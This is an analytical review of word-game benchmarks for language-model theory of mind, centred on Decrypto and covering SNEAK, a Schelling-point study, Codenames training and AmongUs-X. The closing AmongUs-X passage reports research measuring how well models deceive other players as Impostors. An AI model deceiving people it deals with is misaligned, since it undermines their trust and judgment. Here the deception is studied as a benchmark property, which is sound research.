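### What the models answered

Most models did well on the weak versions of both belief tests, and Llama 70B scored slightly higher than Claude 3.7 and o1. On the strong versions, no model passed more than 10% of the time.

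In the perspective-taking test, every model except Llama predicted on nearly every turn that the Interceptor would guess the code, but the Interceptor did so on about 52% of turns. Llama's predictions, however, matched the Interceptor's actual guess less often than the other models' did.

Lupu and colleagues print answers that three of the models gave on the first turn of the same game. The keywords were hill (1), library (2), material (3) and marriage (4), and the code was 1-4-3. Llama and o1 had given the hints "slope", "wedding" and "fabric", and Claude had given "ceremony" instead of "wedding". There was no hint history yet, so the Interceptor could not connect any of these words with a digit. The question included an instruction to think about what information the Interceptor had.

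Llama reasoned that the Interceptor might connect "wedding" with marriage but would not know which digit stood for marriage. It then speculated aimlessly about likely sequences, concluded that the Interceptor's guess would probably be random, and predicted 2-3-4.

Claude began with a list of what the Interceptor knew, and the first item was the four numbered keywords, which contradicts the rules in its prompt. It matched each hint to its keyword, remarked that its hints had been quite straightforward, and predicted 1-4-3. o1 made the same mistake. It wrote that the Interceptor had to connect the hints to "the four secret keywords", listed them with their numbers, and also predicted 1-4-3.

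The researchers then changed o1's prompt to state, with the important words in capitals, that the Interceptor had only the hints and the histories and did not know the keywords. This time o1's hints were "mound", "union" and "fabric". It acknowledged that the Interceptor didn't know the keywords, but reasoned that the hints might suggest a hill, a marriage and a material. It then converted these ideas into digits "in some consistent numbering system" and again arrived at 1-4-3.

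The reminder corrected part of the mistake. Someone who reads "mound" could plausibly think of a hill. But the numbering is as secret as the words, and only the hint history can reveal it. An Interceptor that had guessed all three words would still have had to choose among 24 codes. The paper includes only this one answer to the modified prompt and no overall rate, so it isn't clear how often a reminder would help.

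### Why prediction accuracy is misleading

Scoring the perspective-taking test by prediction accuracy rewards the mistake that the test is meant to detect. An Encoder that always predicts the true code is right whenever the Interceptor intercepts, so it scores about 52% without considering what the Interceptor knows. An Encoder that correctly expects the Interceptor to fail gets no credit unless it also picks the Interceptor's guess from up to 23 wrong codes. Llama's low accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it understood the Interceptor less well than the other models did.

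The chance of an intercept also depends heavily on the turn. If nearly all of these games ended in a second intercept, an intercept rate of 52% means they lasted slightly less than four turns on average. About a quarter of turns were then first turns, on which a guess succeeds only about 4% of the time, so the rate on later turns must have been about 69%. The table shows how some simple prediction methods would score under these estimates.

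| The Encoder's method | Prediction accuracy | Turns on which it forecasts an intercept |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the true code | 52% | 100% |
| Name a random code on the first turn and the true code after that | 52% | 75% |
| Name the true code on a random 52% of turns and a random wrong code on the rest | 28% | 52% |
| Name a random code on every turn | 4% | 4% |

An Encoder that understands the first turn has the same accuracy as one that doesn't, because nobody can predict a random guess. The forecast rate is also hard to interpret, because an Encoder can match the true rate of 52% by choosing turns at random, even though its predictions are then poor.

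Forecasting an intercept on every later turn may not be a mistake. The prompt calls for a single code, so the best answer is the code the Interceptor is most likely to guess. If the Interceptor has a 40% chance of guessing the true code on each of those turns and at most a 20% chance of guessing any other, the true code is the best prediction every time, even though an intercept is less likely than not.

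On the first turn, the Interceptor has no history to use, so forecasting an intercept is plainly wrong. A model that knew this might still name the true code by luck, but only in one game out of 24. The four models must have done so far more often. If a quarter of all turns were first turns, for example, a model that forecast an intercept on 95% of all turns did so on at least 80% of first turns. The printed reasoning of Claude and o1 confirms that luck was not the explanation.

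Only part of the perspective-taking result holds. At least on first turns, most of the tested models treated the Interceptor as if it had information that only the Encoder and Decoder had.

The evidence that Llama did better is weaker. A model that guessed at random would also forecast few intercepts and have low accuracy. Llama's printed answer shows that it understood the situation at least once, but only separate figures for first and later turns would show whether it usually did. A better version of the test would also ask the Encoder for the probability of an intercept, which should be about 4% on the first turn and usually rise as the history grows.

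### A weak test that is too easy and a strong test that is too hard

The weak version is closest to the original Smarties task, since a child who answers "pencils" is repeating what the experimenter has just revealed. But it is very lenient, because a model passes if even one of its four words differs from the real keywords, whether or not it ever believed its answer. The question also contains a clue, because there is little reason to ask what someone thought before a reveal if they already knew the answer.

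The same rule can penalize a good Interceptor. After the hints "steed", "charger" and "mount", almost anyone would guess "horse", so a model that claims to have thought of "horse" is probably right. If all four sets of hints are this obvious, the most reasonable answer to B may be the four real keywords, but the model fails if even one word of its answer to A was wrong. Stronger models are more likely to be in this position, which could explain why Claude and o1 scored slightly below Llama.

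The strong version has the opposite problem. A child in the Smarties task has just said "Smarties" and can remember thinking so. A model that receives prompt B has no record of answering prompt A, so it has to work out what it would have guessed without knowing the keywords. Its reasoning from earlier turns is still in its context and may help, but that reasoning was about matching hints to digits and may not include a guess at each keyword.

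Lupu and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that success probably requires a consistent representation of the keywords or strong counterfactual reasoning. A low score is a sign of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that a model can't recognise a change in its belief. However, if the answer to A stayed in the context, the model could copy it.

A pass also requires all four words in the answer to match. If a model repeated each word independently with a probability of 56%, it would pass only about 10% of the time. A score of 10% could therefore come from a model that reproduced more than half of its earlier guesses.

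Some of these guesses are arbitrary. Before the second turn, only three digits have a hint, so the Interceptor has to invent a keyword for the remaining digit. To pass, it must later invent the same word again. A four-turn game runs the test on only three turns, including the second.

Another problem with Prompt C is that two interceptors may reasonably guess different words. Any child who sees a closed Smarties box will expect Smarties because of the label, but in Decrypto, "sun" and "fame" might lead one player to guess "star" and another "glory". A model that expects a second interceptor to guess differently from itself fails the strong test, even though its expectation may be reasonable.

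Researchers could make the strong scores meaningful by asking prompt A twice, in different words, and measuring how often a model's two answers match without a reveal. If they matched on 80% of turns, a score of 10% after the reveal would be a serious failure, but if they matched on only 12%, the reveal would have made almost no difference. Researchers could also count how many of the real keywords appear in the answer to B but not in the answer to A, which would directly measure how much the revealed information distorts a model's account of its earlier belief.

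In their lay summary for ICML 2026, Lupu and colleagues write that language models have gaps in theory of mind like those of children under five, a comparison that is questionable for the same reasons. In a 1983 experiment by Wimmer and Perner, described in *Agentic Large Language Models*, children had to say where a boy would look for chocolate that his mother had moved. None of the three- to four-year-olds answered correctly, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. But most of the models easily passed the weak test, which is the one that resembles such tasks. The comparison fits the perspective-taking errors better, because Claude and o1 attributed their own view of the game to the Interceptor, much as a young child does with the doll.

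### Are reasoning models worse?

Lupu and colleagues call it surprising that reasoning models are "significantly worse at those tasks than their older counterparts", and the claim also appears in the ICML abstract. The conclusion of the 2025 paper limits the claim to some tasks, but according to a caption in the same paper, Llama did better than recent reasoning models in all three tests.

The results support a much narrower claim. Llama did clearly better on one of the six measures, the rate of intercept forecasts. It was slightly ahead on the two weak tests and behind on prediction accuracy. On the two strong tests, every model did so badly that ranking them would mean little.

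The pattern also doesn't separate reasoning models from others, since GPT-4o is not a reasoning model and it too forecast an intercept on nearly every turn. GPT-4o isn't newer than Llama 3.1 either. OpenAI first released it in May 2024, two months before Meta released Llama 3.1. Llama was the exception among five models from four developers, and these models differ in much more than whether they were trained to reason at length.

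Despite their errors in perspective taking, the reasoning models were often stronger in actual play, both in replays of human games and in matches between models.

Lupu and colleagues suggest that the cause may be reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Developers train reasoning models on many tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. This training always favors giving a definite answer, so a model may learn to give one even when it should conclude that nobody could know. The researchers leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

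GPT-4o's results do not fit this explanation well, but OpenAI has published too little about the model's training to rule it out. DeepSeek 32B was trained on R1's written output and could have acquired the habit that way. The prompt also requires every model to give a definite answer. Llama gave one too, but identified it as a guess.

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind via Reinforcement Learning* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) provides some indirect evidence. Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about what characters in stories and conversations believed, using a different combination of three datasets for each version. The model received 1 point for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. They then tested each version on kinds of questions it had not seen.

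The training worked well on familiar questions, raising accuracy on one set of false-belief questions about conversations from 27% to 91.5%. But when the format changed and the model had to list every character who knew a fact in the same kind of conversation, the best trained version scored 45.9%, compared with 43% before training. On a separate benchmark, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, and the untrained model scored 59.2%.

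One result suggests that the model had learned to exploit patterns in the questions. Sarangi and Salam trained a version on puzzles with up to three levels of belief, such as what one character thinks another thinks a third believes. It answered 73.3% of the one-level puzzles correctly, 86.7% of the three-level ones, and 94.2% of four-level puzzles, which were not in its training data. The untrained model had done worse on puzzles with more levels, as a person would. The stories came from templates, and the researchers think these contain clues that become more useful as the number of levels grows.

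This shows that rewarding correct answers need not produce a general ability to reason about beliefs. It doesn't show that training on mathematics damages that ability. Scores on unfamiliar tests mostly stayed about the same, with some declines, so there was no sign of a large general loss. But the model was small and was trained on questions about beliefs, while the hypothesis concerns training on other subjects.

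The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* offers a different possible explanation, which Gong and colleagues call slow-thinking collapse. They compared reasoning models with others on three theory-of-mind benchmarks and found that accuracy tended to fall as the models' reasoning grew longer. Letting OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini reason longer could make their answers worse, and limiting the length of their reasoning tended to restore their performance. The textbook calls the cause an open question.

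This explanation doesn't fit the Decrypto results well. Claude 3.7 wrote only about 500 tokens per turn in the game, which is typical of the models tested, and its printed answer to the perspective-taking question is short. Claude went wrong at the start of that answer, when it listed the keywords among the things the Interceptor knew. GPT-4o made the same kind of prediction without extended reasoning. The textbook also presents the weakness of reasoning models as a result about Decrypto as a whole, but the evidence for it comes from the belief tests, not from play.

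Both explanations would be easier to test within a single model family. Researchers could give the perspective-taking test to one model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, or to Claude 3.7 with extended thinking on and off. If the first-turn errors appeared only after the training, or only with extended thinking, that would be much better evidence than comparing Llama with o1.

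### The dispute over theory-of-mind tests

Disagreement over how to interpret such tests began in 2023, when Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 could pass classic false-belief tasks, including a version of the Smarties task. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously as a by-product of learning language. Tomer Ullman replied the same year that trivial changes to the tasks, such as making a container transparent, caused the models to fail. Other critics suspected that the models had memorised the tasks from the internet.

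Lupu and colleagues write that their results agree with Ullman's. Both show that a model can pass a familiar test and fail a related one, but the errors are opposite. In Ullman's transparent-container task, the models treated a character as ignorant of something she could see, whereas in Decrypto they treated the Interceptor as knowing something it had never seen. A memorised story about a deceived character could explain the error in Ullman's task, but not the one in Decrypto.

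The Decrypto tests avoid two of the weaknesses that Hu, Sosa and Ullman identified in 2025: memorised test items and doll scenes rewritten as text. But Hu and colleagues also warned against tests that demand skills unrelated to understanding other minds, and the strong belief tests do this when they require a model to reproduce four exact words. The first-turn question is much better because a model needs to do little more than notice that the Interceptor has no keywords and no history.

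In their rock, paper, scissors experiment, Riemer and colleagues found a large gap between predicting a move and acting on the prediction. They object that most tests measure only the ability to predict, which they call literal theory of mind, and not the ability to act on a prediction, which they call functional theory of mind. In *SimpleToM*, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish inferring what a person in a story knows from using that inference to predict or judge the person's behaviour, and they also report a gap.

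Lupu and colleagues argue that a model that forecasts an intercept in the perspective-taking test has both misjudged the Interceptor and failed to act on its forecast, since it should have chosen different hints. The second criticism is only partly fair, because the program asks for the forecast after the Encoder has given its hints, when the model can no longer change them. Claude didn't notice that its hints were straightforward until the question made it look at them again. This shows that the model didn't check its hints properly beforehand, but not that it would ignore a warning.

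In other games, predicting first has helped. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game where two players do best by taking turns getting their preferred option. GPT-4 could predict that the other player would alternate, but it kept choosing its own favourite. When the researchers had it predict the other player's move before choosing its own, coordination improved significantly.

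The same change would be simple to make in Decrypto. The Encoder could draft its hints, predict the Interceptor's guess and then revise the hints before anyone else saw them. This might not help at all if the model makes its predictions as though the Interceptor knew the keywords. It would then predict that every clear hint would be intercepted, so its predictions couldn't show which of two clear hints was safer. With "wing" and "turbulence" already in the history, for example, "two" is a safer hint for "plane" than "pilot". Researchers could ask models to compare such hints directly, which would test the part of perspective taking that matters most for good play.

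## Whether other experiments and newer models show the same weaknesses

The newest model in the Decrypto experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Lupu and colleagues still describe the reasoning models they tested as state of the art in their ICML 2026 abstract, without naming them. There seem to be no published Decrypto results for ordinary models released since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 2026 ToM2Vec experiments included the game, but to test an added technique.

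It is therefore unknown whether newer models still play Decrypto badly. Other games with similar demands offer indirect evidence, some of it on models from 2026, and help show whether the weaknesses are specific to Decrypto. In *MindGames* (2026), the organisers of a NeurIPS 2025 competition argue that single-game benchmarks can't capture the sustained reasoning needed to deal with other agents.

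### Clues that reveal a secret word

The closest match to the Encoder's task comes from the party game The Chameleon. All players but one know which word on a list is the secret. Each gives a clue to prove that they know it, and the chameleon, who doesn't, tries to blend in and work out the word. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) reduces the game to a single message.

A model receives a category, a list of up to 12 words in it, and one of those words as the secret. It then writes a message of one to five words, and language models in two other roles read it. The ally knows the secret and has to pick the message from among five decoys written without knowledge of the secret. The chameleon sees the category, the list and the message, and has to guess the secret.

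Both give probabilities for their possible answers. Avsian and Heck rescale these so that a random guess counts as 0 and certainty as 1. With six messages and 12 words, usefulness U and leakage L are

U = (p_ally − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6) and L = (p_cham − 1/12) / (1 − 1/12),

where p_ally is the probability the ally gives the right message and p_cham the probability the chameleon gives the secret. Negative values count as 0. The message's combined score is U × (1 − L). If the ally is 90% sure of the right message and the chameleon 50% sure of the secret, U is 0.88, L is about 0.45 and the score is 0.48.

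The logarithm of this score is log U + log(1 − L), which has the same form as the Encoder's utility in the Decrypto appendix when the weights β and ε are both 1.

For the secret "dog", the message "fetch" was perfectly useful, but its leakage was 99.9%. "Rabbit" is a much better message for "hat". Someone who knows the secret can connect the two because magicians pull rabbits out of hats, but "rabbit" doesn't lead easily from the list to the word.

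The full test has 1,394 tasks in 117 categories. Three models (Mixtral-8x7B, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen 2.5-72B) each played both the ally and the chameleon, and Avsian and Heck averaged their results. The table gives percentages for six of the nine models tested, for the people, and for two simple baselines. The last column is the share of messages that the ally ranked first while the chameleon did not rank the secret first.

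| Source of the message | Usefulness | Leakage | Combined score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three answers) | 91 | 34 | 59 | 55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 | 34 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95 | 67 | 29 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| Synonym of the category | 31 | 8 | 28 | 30 |
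| Synonym of the secret | 76 | 71 | 12 | 12 |

Most of the models wrote messages that the ally recognised easily, but the chameleon usually worked them out too. Several models leaked about as much as a plain synonym of the secret would. Lupu and colleagues found the same pattern in Decrypto with models about a year older.

The rows for Gemini and GPT-5.4 look unreliable. Gemini's usefulness is only seven points above a random word's, which suggests that something went wrong with its output. GPT-5.4's leakage rose from 50% to 69% when Avsian and Heck repeated the scoring with new decoys. The chameleon never sees the decoys, so the two figures probably come from different sets of messages. But GPT-5.4's combined score hardly changed.

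As in Decrypto, a very simple method did surprisingly well. Using a synonym of the category earned a higher combined score than seven of the nine models. But this result depends on the decoys, which originally came from WordNet. With decoys written by a language model, the synonym's score fell from 28% to 14%, below the scores of all six models that Avsian and Heck retested.

People and models had different instructions, which weakens the comparison between them. The models were told that the message should "strongly hint at the secret word", that they should consider what set the secret apart from the other words, and that they should avoid messages that fit many of the words equally well. Their prompt mentioned an opponent only indirectly. People read nearly the opposite advice, which was to make the secret hard to guess for someone who doesn't know it and to avoid its most distinctive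 feature if that would give it away.

A model that followed its instructions faithfully would leak information to the eavesdropper. This may be why Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Gemma 3, an older model with 27 billion parameters.

For the human score, Avsian and Heck also kept only the best of three people's answers to each of 117 tasks. If the three answers succeeded or failed independently, an individual success rate of 23% would produce roughly the 55% in the table, because 1 − 0.77³ is about 0.54. Some tasks are harder than others, so answers to the same task probably tend to succeed or fail together, and the true individual rate is probably higher than 23%. But it could still be much closer to the models' rates than 55% is.

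The leakage figures depend on how well a language model imitates a human guesser. When five people each played the chameleon on 117 messages, the evaluator models agreed with the most common human guess on 67% of the messages. Agreement was 89% for the ally's task.

One experiment suggests that some models can leak less. Avsian and Heck had three models each write a message and then a second message based on the first, which moves the clue one association further from the secret. Gemma's leakage fell from 59% to 26%. Its usefulness also fell, from 92% to 63%, but its combined score rose from 35% to 41%. Qwen3-235B's combined score rose from 26% to 34%, while GPT-5.4's rose by less than two points. Having the models write several candidates and check them did not clearly help.

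SNEAK also differs from Decrypto in that a single clue can give away the secret. The chameleon sees a list of words that includes the secret, so "fetch" gives away "dog" at once. In Decrypto, the same clue would be safe on the first turn and become risky only when later clues, such as "leash" or "bark", pointed to the same word. SNEAK has no later turns, so it can't test whether models keep track of what they have already revealed.

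SNEAK therefore supports the finding that models choose obvious hints, but it doesn't show that they can't do better, because its prompt encourages such hints. The worked example in Decrypto's prompt may do the same. Giving the models the instructions that humans received would be an easy and much more informative test.

### Choosing the word a partner will choose

In Decrypto's perspective-taking test, several models treated the Interceptor as if it knew the keywords. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) tested for a similar mistake in a purely cooperative game. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same list of four words. They win if they pick the same word without communicating, so they need to find a Schelling point, a choice that stands out to both.

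In one scenario, the players are a tailor and a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows what, and the prompt states this clearly to both players.

If the tailor and the surgeon know each other's professions, they should choose "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and the tailor should realise this. If neither knows the other's profession, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

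The Google researchers tested 14 models on ten such scenarios. Each model played every scenario under all three conditions with each of three prompts, or 90 games in all. One prompt asked only for an answer, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the third told the model to think about what each player knew.

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions. Most of the other models failed in more than half of their games even when both players knew everything. When only one player knew the other's profession, they succeeded in around 20% to 30% of games, mostly because the informed player didn't allow for the partner's ignorance. When neither knew, nearly all failed under the first two prompts, and most succeeded in only 10% to 30% of games under the third. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly in this condition unless the prompt told it to think about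 what the players knew.

A tailor who picks "fabric" for a partner who knows nothing about the tailor makes much the same mistake as an Encoder who expects an Interceptor to know the keywords, because both act as if private information were shared. The mistake is easier to interpret in the new test because it affects a choice in the game, not just an answer to a question about another player. Rocca and colleagues also found many cases in which models described both players' knowledge correctly but still chose different words. Riemer and colleagues found a similar gap earlier in rock, paper, scissors.

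The expected answers are open to some dispute. Any match wins the game, but Rocca and colleagues count a match on a word other than the expected one as accidental. With no information about the partner, "stitches" might stand out because it is linked to two other words, just as "bicycle" stands out because it is linked to none. No human pairs have played the game, so there is no evidence of which word people would choose. But doubts about the expected answers can't explain most of the failures, because in nearly all of them at least one player chose the word for its own profession.

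The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro needs more caution because that model wrote the ten scenarios, including the intended links between words and professions. It was also the only large frontier model in the study. The others were a lightweight Gemini model and open models with 1 to 31 billion parameters. The results show that one leading model from 2026 avoids most of these errors under favourable conditions, but they provide little evidence about other developers' models.

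Even so, these results count against the idea that reasoning models are generally worse at taking another player's perspective. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a reasoning model, was clearly the best of the 14. Prompts that asked for reasoning also tended to reduce accidental matches, although only the most capable models made more of the expected matches as a result. The study supports Decrypto's finding that models confuse their own knowledge with another player's, but only for certain models and conditions.

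This experiment has no eavesdropper, and nobody has to invent a hint, so a model could get a perfect score and still be poor at judging which of two hints an Interceptor would find easier to decode.

### Training a model to give clues

If models give poor hints because they lack practice, training on a word game might help. In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards*, Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 models (1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters) on a simplified version of Codenames. This version omits the neutral words and the assassin, the word that ends the game for a team that picks it, leaving only target words and words to avoid.

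The models practised both giving clues and guessing. When a model gave a clue, a second model that didn't change during training, Gemini 2.5 Flash, guessed which words it meant. The reward was

(targets found / all targets) − (wrong words chosen / all wrong words) − (guesses not on the board / all guesses).

With four targets and five words to avoid, the reward is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 if the guesser finds three targets and picks one wrong word. A computer can calculate this without a human judging the clue, so training is cheap. The whole project used 3,680 training examples and cost about $3,000.

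Deshpande and colleagues wanted to make the models more creative and measured success mainly on other tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model improved on 20 of 23 measures of creativity, but most gains were small. On a test of finding one word that connects three others, its accuracy rose from 34.3% to 35.1%, or two more correct answers out of 271.

The trained model did worse on NYT Connections, a puzzle in which players sort 16 words into four groups. It completely solved 47% of the puzzles, compared with 51% before training. It reasoned for longer and more often put the same word in two groups. With its reasoning switched off, it did as well as the original model. The smaller models gained more on mathematics and science questions, but some of these tests were very small. The smallest model's rise from 43% to 57% on one mathematics competition amounts to four more problems out of 30.

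The main results don't include a before-and-after score for the clues, so they don't show how much the models improved at the game. They also don't measure any change in theory of mind. An appendix lists a task about where a character will search for an object, but the main results don't include a score for it.

The training also rewards a different kind of clue from the one Decrypto needs. In most of the practice boards, all the targets come from one topic, so the ideal clue names that topic, such as "ocean" for "tide", "wave" and "salt". In Decrypto, a hint that names the topic helps the Interceptor for the rest of the game. A Codenames clue has to steer a teammate away from certain words, but no opponent gains by understanding it or comparing it with earlier clues. Such training might improve a model's word associations while making its Decrypto hints more obvious.

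Researchers could adapt the method by adding a second fixed model as the Interceptor, which would see the hint history but not the keywords. The Encoder would earn a reward when the Decoder guessed correctly and lose it when the Interceptor did. The reward would also have to count intercepts on later turns, or the Encoder would learn to give hints that were safe on the current turn but helped the Interceptor later.

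Such training carries another risk, seen in the cooperative card game Hanabi. *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026) reports on agents that scored 23.9 out of 25 when paired with themselves but 3.1 when paired with agents from separate runs of the same training method, because each had developed its own conventions for what a move meant. A Decrypto team that trained only with itself could similarly invent a private code, as matched word-association programs do when they use very distant hints. A fixed guesser makes this less likely, but the model may still adapt too closely to that guesser. Mirakhor's own method trains an agent with several types of partner and scored about 24 in both kinds of pairing, so the problem can be overcome in Hanabi.

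The Codenames study shows that word games can provide an automatic reward for training and that this training affects other abilities unevenly. It is not evidence for or against the idea that training would fix the weaknesses models show in Decrypto.

### Win rates that miss deception

Lupu and colleagues looked beyond win rates because most teams of language models almost never won. Mirakhor's Carnegie Mellon University thesis gives a more general reason for looking beyond them. It includes AmongUs-X, a test based on the video game Among Us, in which a few Impostors try to eliminate the other players, the Crewmates, without being identified. The players move around a map, then meet to discuss what they saw and vote on whom to expel.

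An Impostor can win without deceiving anybody, by avoiding everyone until time runs out. To measure deception separately, Mirakhor asked each player before and after every discussion how likely each of the others was to be an Impostor. An Impostor's deception score is the average fall in the Crewmates' suspicion. If three Crewmates suspect an Impostor with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 before a discussion and 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 after it, the score is −0.1, because suspicion rose by an average of 0.1.

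The experiments covered more than 8,700 games and 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. (The abstract calls them 21 model families, but the results treat them as individual models.) In games between different models, win-based ratings correlated strongly with Crewmates' ability to identify Impostors (0.81). For Impostors, the ratings correlated only weakly with deception (0.22) and more strongly with a measure of survival (0.47).

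Mirakhor's conclusion that the ratings do not capture deception at all is slightly too strong, because with about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.25 to 0.60. The deception scores also varied little, which makes any relationship with the ratings harder to detect. Every model's score was negative when it played against copies of itself, meaning that Crewmates suspected the Impostors more after the discussion than before.

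Those negative scores don't prove that the models are bad liars, because crewmates share real evidence in a discussion, and suspicion of an Impostor would often rise however well that player lied. The program also compares players' claims about where they were with its own records, and can label a claim as a lie in the listeners' prompts. A fairer measure would compare the rise in suspicion with the change when the Impostor stays silent.

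Among the open models, larger ones were better at detecting Impostors but no better at deceiving Crewmates. Similarly, larger models in Decrypto were much better at intercepting hints but only slightly better at writing hints that escaped interception. In both games, greater size helped models interpret what others said more than control what others would conclude. The tasks differ, however, because an Impostor has to make people believe something false, while an Encoder gives true hints and only has to keep their meaning from one listener.

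AmongUs-X supports Lupu and colleagues' decision to report more than wins, but it also shows that they could measure more. Intercepts, miscommunications and game length are still outcomes, and luck or an opponent's mistake can change them. Mirakhor found that the players' stated beliefs were well calibrated, so events they considered 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. This suggests that researchers could also ask a Decrypto Interceptor how likely each possible code is, before and after it reads the hints. At present, if the hints raise the Interceptor's confidence in the true code from 5% to 45% but it guesses another code, the benchmark records the turn as if the hints had revealed nothing.
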